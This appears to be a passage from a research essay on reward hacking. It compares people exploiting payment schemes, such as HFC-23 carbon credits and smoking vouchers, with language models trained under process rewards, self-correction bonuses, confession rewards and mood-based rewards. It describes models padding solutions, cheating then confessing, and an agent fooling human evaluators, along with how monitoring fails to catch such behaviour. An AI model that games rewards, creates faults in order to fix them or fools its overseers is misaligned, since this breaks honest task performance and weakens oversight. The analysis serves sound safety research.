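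This risk grows when the model scores its own output. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes loops in which one model both writes and scores successive drafts, and the scores rise while the drafts move away from what the developer wanted. The higher score records an improvement that never happened, much like a false report that a spill was wiped up.

### Paying for each step

A model that gets only a 1 or a 0 at the end of a long solution learns little about which step went wrong. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps, usually with a second model trained to judge them. If the developer adds up the scores, every further step brings more reward.

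Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this in a small model learning to solve mathematics problems. It wrote more and more steps, some of them only a word or an emoji. One solution began with five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78. Later steps scored as little as 0.12, but their scores were still positive and raised the total to 146.42. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct final answers.

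Like mopping a clean floor, this padding wastes effort without creating a problem. Adding up step scores could also reward errors. Suppose each step's score is the chance of reaching the right answer from there, and that chance is 0.8 partway through a solution. The model writes a wrong step, which lowers the chance to 0.3, and then a correction, which restores it to 0.8. The two steps earn a total of 1.1, although the chance of success is no higher than before.

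Automatic scoring can further inflate the score of a wrong step. Developers often estimate a step's score by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and counting the successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step gets undeserved credit when the model corrects the error later and still reaches the right answer. The paper proposes using another model to detect these later corrections and fix the labels before training on them.

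#### Two ways to stop the padding

Gao and colleagues first tested more obvious remedies on solutions they had padded themselves. Even with a length penalty, a solution padded with nonsense or repeated steps could earn more reward than the original. They then proposed two rules of their own.

The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and changes any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and an emoji that scores 0.2 gets −0.7. Adding steps can no longer raise the model's total reward but can still lower it, so the model might learn to write fewer steps than it needs.

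The second rule, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and ignores the last step's score. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before a final step that states the answer. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The rewards from the first step onward add up to 0.9, from the second to 0.8 and from the third to 0.7, because the scores in between cancel. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the correctness of the final answer. Ten filler steps scoring 0.2 each, inserted after the first step, would add 2 to a plain sum of the scores but leave the Delta total at 0.9.

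Delta subtracts the new score from the old one, the reverse of a reward for progress. This stops later steps from adding to the reward for earlier ones, but it does not reward improvement. A wrong step that scores 0.3 gets credit of 0.3, however well the model repairs it afterwards. Gao and colleagues report that both rules consistently stabilised training across several models.

#### Paying for progress in both directions

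The method in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does reward improvement. The reward for a step is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer after the step, minus the chance before it. In the example, the wrong step would receive −0.5 and the correction +0.5. Restating the question receives zero because it doesn't change the chance of success. The paper presents the method as an application of potential functions, and it has the same protection, because the rewards over a whole solution add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start.

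The chance of reaching a correct answer depends on which model finishes the solution. If it is the model in training, the reward adds nothing, because ordinary training on final answers already makes the same adjustments. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a second model, called the prover, and estimate its chance of finishing the solution correctly. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so neither does much to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Useful provers lie between these extremes and can even be weaker than the model in training.

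Earlier automatic rewards for individual steps had beaten rewards for the whole solution by only 1 or 2 per cent. Setlur and colleagues report that rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent and needed a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. They attribute this to better exploration, since a step that makes progress earns reward even if the solution later fails.

Process rewards do not always produce good results. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested a wide range of them, varying how solutions were divided into steps and how each step was judged. None worked on any of the three model sizes or either of the two datasets. Where a plausible signal existed, it suited only one kind of task.

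### Repairing someone else's code

A programmer who earns money for fixing bugs has a reason to write them. The usual tests of code repair avoid giving a language model the same incentive. Tasks taken from real software projects, such as those in the benchmark SWE-bench, come with two lists of tests. Tests on the first list fail because of the bug and must pass after the repair. Tests on the second already pass and must still pass afterwards. The model succeeds only if every test on both lists passes at the end.

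This reward depends on the final state of the code, although it is described in terms of tests changing from failing to passing. Suppose 3 tests fail at the start and 40 pass, and two models both get all 43 to pass. One of them also breaks five working functions along the way, making one test fail for each, and then repairs them. Both models get a reward of 1. If the developer instead gave a reward of 1 each time a test went from failing to passing, the model that broke and repaired the functions would get 8 and the other would get 3.

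The second list also discourages a model from breaking something else while fixing the bug, but only where there are tests. Damage to an untested feature doesn't lower the model's reward.

The starting point matters as much as the tests, because the bug comes from the project's history and the model cannot have introduced it. A developer who has a model write a program and then debug it loses that protection and has to rely on something like SCoRe's zero discount instead.

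A model trained on mistakes it did not make, however, can learn to repair those without learning to repair its own. Kumar and colleagues tested models on faulty programs written by an older model, PaLM 2. Ordinary training on pairs of wrong and corrected programs raised the success rate from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6. But when the same model revised its own programs, its success rate fell by 1.8 percentage points between the first and second versions, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2 points.

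Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted mistakes into correct reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them, without training the models to produce the mistakes. The training hardly helped, even on simple tasks. Models that caught their own errors often repeated them. A developer may therefore have to let a model work on its own errors to teach it self-correction, and a badly designed bonus could then reward the model for making errors.

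### Admitting a fault

Developers also want models to report their own misconduct, such as cheating to pass a test. *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, explores this idea. Any such training has to reward the report, and a carelessly chosen reward would also reward the misconduct.

Suppose a model can get a task's reward of 1 by fooling the checker. The developer adds 0.5 for a good report and, during training, has another way to find out what the model did. The table compares three rules for the report.

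| Conduct | 0.5 for admitting a fault | 0.5 for an accurate report | 0.5 for an accurate report, but an admission cancels the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task honestly and reports no fault | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and denies it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, a model earns the most reward by cheating and then confessing, just as patients on a ward that gave tokens for wiping up spills would gain by spilling things. Under the third, honest work is the best choice for a model that can do it. But a model that has already cheated does better by denying it, so the developer stops hearing about the cases that matter most.

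Under the middle rule, the reward for the report depends only on whether it is accurate, and the reward for the task doesn't depend on the report, so the model gains nothing by having a fault to confess or by hiding one. The rule doesn't deter cheating, because a model that cheats still gets the 1 for the task. Developers can use the confessions to improve the checker, but if they base the penalty for cheating on the model's own admission, they are back to using the third rule.

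Even a sensible rule may not produce steady results. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding a user's mood

A company could also score a whole conversation by how the user feels. A satisfaction rating at the end rewards the user's final state rather than any improvement in it. This may encourage flattery, but a model gains nothing by upsetting the user first, unless people give higher ratings when a model fixes a problem it caused than when the conversation goes smoothly.

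Rewarding an improvement in mood is riskier, and how much riskier depends on how the company measures the improvement. Suppose a user starts a conversation with a mood of 6 out of 10 and ends it at 8. If the company compares only the starting and final moods, the model receives a reward of 2, whether or not it first lowers the user's mood to 4. If the company adds up every rise and ignores the falls, the model receives a reward of 4 when it first lowers the mood to 4. Measuring the starting mood after the model's first reply has the same weakness as SCoRe's bonus, because the model can influence the starting score.

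Measuring mood before the model says anything solves this within one conversation, but not across conversations. A user who has come to depend on the model and dropped other company for it might return the next day at 4 instead of 6. Bringing them back to 8 then earns a reward of 4, twice as much as before. Their mood fell between conversations, when nobody was measuring it, and each new conversation resets the baseline, as if staff wiped a new-best record every month.

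Whether training could teach a model to exploit this depends on whether the return includes rewards from later conversations. If every conversation is a separate episode, it doesn't, and the incentive disappears for the same reason as in SCoRe. A developer who rewards a model for results over weeks, perhaps so that it will serve a user's lasting welfare, brings the incentive back. The developer could penalize the model for any fall in the user's mood since the previous conversation, but that would also penalize it for falls it didn't cause, such as those after a bad day at work.

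This argument rests on the arithmetic of the reward, and a user's mood is much harder to measure than how clean a floor is. A company could test the argument by giving two copies of a model the same average reward, one for users' mood at set times and the other for improvement in mood during conversations. If the second copy's users started conversations in a worse mood as the weeks passed, and the first copy's users did not, the reward for improvement would be the likely cause.

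## What carries over from people to trained models

The token economy studies contain no clear case of someone creating a problem to be rewarded for fixing it. This may be because most of the rules left nothing to gain from doing so. Another possible explanation is that people seldom create problems even when they would gain from it. If so, ward records are a poor guide to trained models, which may lack the habits and scruples that held patients back. Schemes outside hospitals and prisons that paid well for removing a problem can help decide between these explanations.

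### Credits for burning waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, also produce HFC-23, a waste gas they would normally release into the air. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism gave factories in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air, and they could sell these credits to polluters in richer countries. A factory that burned one tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned 11,700 credits.

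Burning HFC-23 cost less than 1 euro per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above 24 euros in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), the researcher Michael Wara complained that this one industry was absorbing the money rich countries spent to cut emissions in poorer ones.

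Engineers can change how much HFC-23 a factory makes by adjusting the process. At a waste rate of 3 per cent, the factory produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22. Burning that much earned 351 credits, or 3,510 euros at 10 euros a credit. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) cites an estimate that, in the most favourable case, the credits were worth four to five times the cost of making the HCFC-22.

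The UN regulators had foreseen the danger and set two limits. A factory could earn credits only up to its highest annual output of HCFC-22 between 2000 and 2004. The regulators also gave no credit for waste above 3 per cent, or above the factory's lowest annual rate in those years if that was lower.

Many factories seem to have planned production around these limits. UN technical advisers reported in the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001* that twelve stopped making HCFC-22 when they reached their output limit, six continued past it and two stayed below it. One factory that Carbon Market Watch examined made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the limit, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues* suggests a possible innocent explanation, that managers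 may have scheduled annual maintenance for after they reached the limit.

Maintenance schedules do not explain the waste rates. Two factories used up their annual allowance early and then could earn no credits for a whole reporting period. Both made much less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 in that period than when the gas earned credits. One of them, in China, averaged 1.1 per cent over five months of normal output, although its lowest annual rate before the scheme was 1.64 per cent. The difference is 5.4 tonnes of waste gas, or about 63,000 credits, for every 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22.

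To expose deliberate untidying on a ward, staff could stop paying for repairs and see whether the problems become rarer. Only two factories provided a similar test, and the UN advisers concluded that Carbon Market Watch's allegations were correct for some factories but not all. The two factories that stayed below their output limit could have earned more by producing more. Carbon Market Watch suggests that their managers either did not notice the opportunity or did not want to take it.

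#### Russian factories without limits

Two chemical sites in Russia provide a stronger test, because their limits ended while the payments continued. They took part in a related Kyoto scheme in which the Russian government approved the projects itself. Both sites made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas used in electrical equipment. Making SF₆ creates its own potent waste stream.

In June 2011, two projects covering three of the four production plants adopted new rules without the limits and backdated them to January 2010. The fourth plant's project never had limits. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in the records that waste at the plants that dropped the limits rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 to levels never seen there before, and stayed high (*Has JI reduced GHG emissions?*, 2015). At one plant, the rate of SF₆ waste reached 16.9 per cent, up from 2 per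 cent (Yeo, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, 2015).

Most of the increase came from making more waste per tonne of product, so higher sales cannot explain it. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of all their credits for the periods without limits. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing. The timing is still persuasive, because several plants changed at once, just when extra waste became valuable.

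Because the factories burned the extra gas, the harm to the climate came from the credits, which allowed buyers elsewhere to emit more. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that this harm was small overall in the UN scheme. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that the excess credits were roughly balanced by gas that factories burned without receiving credits. Their estimate depends on projections of what the factories would otherwise have emitted. It also covers only the net effect on the climate, so even if it is right, a factory could still have made extra waste gas for the money.

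The HFC-23 record makes it hard to believe that people generally leave a profitable loop alone. Still, a factory manager has engineers and exact measurements and could gain millions of euros, whereas a patient on a ward might gain a few cigarettes.

### Vouchers for giving up smoking

*Financial incentives for smoking cessation in pregnancy* (Ierfino, Mantzari and colleagues, 2015) reports a study designed partly to measure cheating among people with modest rewards to gain. At a hospital in Chesterfield, England, 239 pregnant smokers joined a scheme with up to 32 visits. A woman received a shopping voucher at each visit if she reported that she had stopped smoking and passed a breath test. The first voucher was worth £8 and each later one was worth £1 more than the one before, for a possible total of £752.

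The breath test detects smoking only in the previous few hours, so the researchers also tested the women's urine when they joined, and their saliva at four later points, for longer-lasting traces of tobacco. Ten women, or 4 per cent, claimed at least one voucher while their saliva showed that they were still smoking. Together they received between £2,649 and £3,607 of the £37,490 the scheme paid out.

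That is a low rate, given how easily a smoker could pass the breath test. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the saliva tests covered few of the visits and some women may have remembered when to expect them. In an earlier trial among people with serious mental illnesses, which Ierfino and colleagues also cite, 37 per cent of participants offered rewards passed a breath test, but only 7 per cent passed the stricter test. This suggests that about four in five claims of having quit were false. The rate of cheating in one scheme is evidently a poor guide to the rate in another.

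These women made false reports. Manufacturing a problem would have meant taking up smoking, or putting off quitting, in order to join. Every woman who joined tested positive for smoking in a urine test, so nobody got in by smoking a single cigarette before the appointment. But the test could not show whether a woman had kept smoking in order to qualify.

Ierfino and colleagues looked for such delays by comparing the hospital's records. During the study, 21 per cent of women were smokers at their first visit, against 18 per cent in each of the two previous years, or about 77 more smokers than at the earlier rate. They think the most likely explanation is that the hospital had just begun giving every pregnant woman a breath test, which would reveal smokers who had previously denied it.

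Once a woman had joined, she could not profit by starting again and quitting again. If she failed the test when she was due £20, she lost the £20 and her next voucher was worth only £8. The table shows which of the five premises for profiting from a manufactured problem held in each scheme.

| Premise | HFC-23 credits with limits | Russian credits without limits | Smoking vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
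| Someone pays for removing the problem | Yes | Yes | Partly: vouchers were for not smoking, but only smokers could join |
| The person paid can cause it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causing it costs less than the payment | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, given the risk to the baby |
| The payment can be collected repeatedly | Yes, up to the limits | Yes | No, since a relapse lost money |
| Nobody traces it, or the fine is small | Yes, there was no fine | Yes, there was no fine | Yes, for a woman who delayed quitting |

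The factories recorded the waste in their own reports, so it was easy to detect, but nobody charged them for making it. The factories, where all the premises held, manufactured waste on a large scale. The pregnant women, for whom some of the premises failed, showed at most a weak sign of delay. This fits the view that the rules mattered more than people's reluctance, but factory managers and pregnant women differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

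### How a model comes to exploit a rule

A factory manager can read the crediting rules, realise that waste is worth money and change the process before earning any credits. An agent usually has to try a behaviour before training can reinforce it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the block over instead. Once it had flipped the block and scored well, training made flipping more likely, without the robot having to understand the rule.

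A language model may be able to find a loophole in either of these ways, because it can also read a description of its task and reason about what a checker will accept.

Finding a loophole by accident takes many attempts. The Draper token economy ran for 420 days with about 22 men at a time, or about 9,240 man-days. If each man had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of happening to make a mess and clean it up for points, there would be a 40 per cent chance that nobody did so during the whole project. At the same rate, a training run with a million attempts would contain about 100 cases. Each case would adjust the same model, whereas an inmate who found a trick would have to show it to the others for it to spread.

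Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good training algorithm may also find an intricate way, which a weaker one would miss, to exploit a small error in the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites experiments in which researchers wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

People also come to a reward scheme with habits, scruples and a concern for what others think. A pregnant woman who could gain £752 by putting off quitting smoking may care far more about her baby. In the condition for a profitable manufactured problem, γ(b − r) > d + pf, that concern makes d, the loss from causing the problem, very large. For a robot trained from scratch, d includes only what the designer has put into the reward. If the designer forgets to include a penalty for breaking a vase, d is zero when the robot breaks one.

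A language model does not start from nothing, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can work somewhat like habit. Suppose the original model dirties and then cleans a room in one attempt in 10,000, for a return of 0.62, and otherwise leaves it clean, for a return of 0. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of dirtying the room by

e^(0.62/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 490-fold, and the model dirties the room in roughly 5 per cent of attempts. With β at 0.05, it does so in 96 per cent. A habit of this kind can therefore hold against a small reward and give way almost completely when the reward doubles, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

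#### Changing the rule

Staff can revise a rule when they see people exploiting it, as they did at Draper when men slipped out between checks. But revision can be slow. Factories began earning HFC-23 credits in 2006, and the UN board didn't suspend the crediting rules until 2010, according to CDM Watch (2011). Revision can also make matters worse, as it did in Russia, where the limits disappeared while the same problem in the UN scheme was drawing wide attention.

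A developer may leave the reward unchanged for a whole training run, which gives a model time to exploit it thoroughly. The damage can also come suddenly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes cases in which measured reward and real performance rose together until real performance collapsed. The measured reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that would have missed the collapse.

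On the other hand, a developer who notices the problem can stop the run, restore a copy of the model from before the collapse and retrain it with a better reward, whereas a hospital can't return its patients to the state they were in before they learned a trick.

### Whether reward is a kind of pay

A patient wants the cigarettes that tokens buy, but a model in training receives nothing it can spend. It may not represent its reward at all, let alone want it. If so, words such as "earn", "profit" and "incentive" suggest a motive that may not exist, and it seems a mistake to predict a model's behavior from which actions would be rewarded.

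The prediction that a model will make messes does not require it to want reward, though the objection is a good one against saying that it makes them for that reason. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* treats training as a search through successive policies that tends to move towards those with higher reward. If an agent sometimes dirties a room and then cleans it, and this brings a higher return than leaving the room alone, the search will tend towards policies that do it more often. The agent does not need to want reward for this to happen, and neither did the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. The condition γ(b − r) > d + pf does not depend on motive either, because it compares the returns from two courses of action.

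The objection does matter for some predictions. Training cannot directly reinforce a loop that the agent never tries during training, however high the loop's return would be, but a manager who wants money may find the same loop by reading the rules.

People often change their conduct when payment stops, as the managers of the Chinese factory apparently did. A model that has finished training no longer changes in response to reward, so a habit of making messes can persist when nobody is rewarding the cleaning. Withdrawing payment is therefore a good way to test whether it caused a person's habit, but a poor way to test a finished model. A developer would have to train another copy without the reward.

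A sign announcing a fine can also deter a patient before anyone has been fined, but an agent that learns only from experience has to incur the fine first. Suppose the fine for dirtying a room is 100 and the chance of detection is 1 per cent. The average fine of 1 per cycle is more than the 0.62 that a cycle brings, so the robot would do better to leave the room clean. But it has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first 100 cycles unpunished, in which case training will have reinforced every one of them.

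### Which remedies transfer

Rewarding a state, such as a clean room, carries over directly from a ward to a simulation because the arithmetic is the same. So does penalizing damage by as much as its repair is rewarded. If the HFC-23 scheme had charged factories for each tonne of waste gas they made at the same rate it paid them to burn it, they would have had no reason to make more. In a simulation, the developer can measure the room at every step and apply such a penalty automatically, but a robot in a real house may have only a camera, which would miss dirt hidden under the rug.

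Rewarding each improvement only once also transfers, and software can keep the necessary record without a patient who forgets it or disputes it.

Lowering the payment is less reliable. Munnings and colleagues report that the Chinese government taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent. A factory still kept 3.50 euros from a credit that sold for 10, and burning the gas cost less than 1, so producing extra waste could still be profitable.

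#### Starting points

A starting point works as a safeguard only if the person being paid cannot change it. The UN's limits depended on factory records from 2000 to 2004, but the HFC-23 programme became public in 2003. Of 19 factories, 14 had their highest output in 2004. Demand was growing, so this does not prove that managers raised output to get a higher limit, but they had an incentive to do so, just as a pupil has an incentive to do badly on the September test.

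The regulators later replaced the factories' own waste rates with a fixed ceiling of 1 per cent. Since even the best factory had averaged 1.1 per cent without credits, no factory could gain by making more waste per tonne. A factory could still earn 117 credits for each extra tonne of HCFC-22, up to its output limit. Carbon Market Watch had proposed a ceiling of 0.2 per cent, which would have cut that to about 23 credits.

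A developer can control the starting point much better than a ward can. A simulated room can begin each attempt with the same dirt, and a bug for a model to fix can come from a program someone else wrote. The developer can also decide how much later rewards count, while a ward cannot make patients stop caring about future tokens. SCoRe, for example, gave a model's first answer no credit for the second answer.

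#### Refusing to pay

Refusing to reward manufactured problems is easier in training than in the real world. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) explains the regulator's difficulty with a simple game. A company decides whether to start a polluting project, and the regulator then decides whether to give credits for cleaning up the pollution. Once the project is running, refusing credits means the pollution goes into the air, so the regulator does better to give them. The company knows this and can ignore any earlier threat to refuse. Repeating the game does not help, because the company still does best by starting the project every time.

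An attendant who finds a puddle is in much the same position as Calel's regulator, because somebody has to mop it up before a patient slips. In a simulation, a puddle can stay until the attempt ends without hurting anyone, so the developer can withhold the reward whenever the agent made the puddle itself. The agent's behavior will adjust to that rule during training.

#### Remedies that need someone to look

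Spot checks, honest self-reports and fines for hidden misconduct transfer less well, because they depend on people who can tell what happened. The Russian credits show how supervision can fail even with professional auditors. The original documents for two of the projects recorded that old incinerators had already been destroying some HFC-23, but the 2011 revisions said they had not. A different auditing firm confirmed each version, and the firm that confirmed the revisions also approved reports showing more gas burned than the factory had made.

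People who judge a model's work can be misled in similar ways. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained on human judgements to grasp an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping the object.

Detection is harder in training because there are far more attempts to check. Draper's staff had only about 22 men to watch. If people review 1,000 attempts out of a million, the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent, and a fine has to exceed 620 to outweigh a gain of 0.62. An automatic monitor could check every attempt, but any way of making a mess that it consistently misses would carry no fine, and training would reinforce it.
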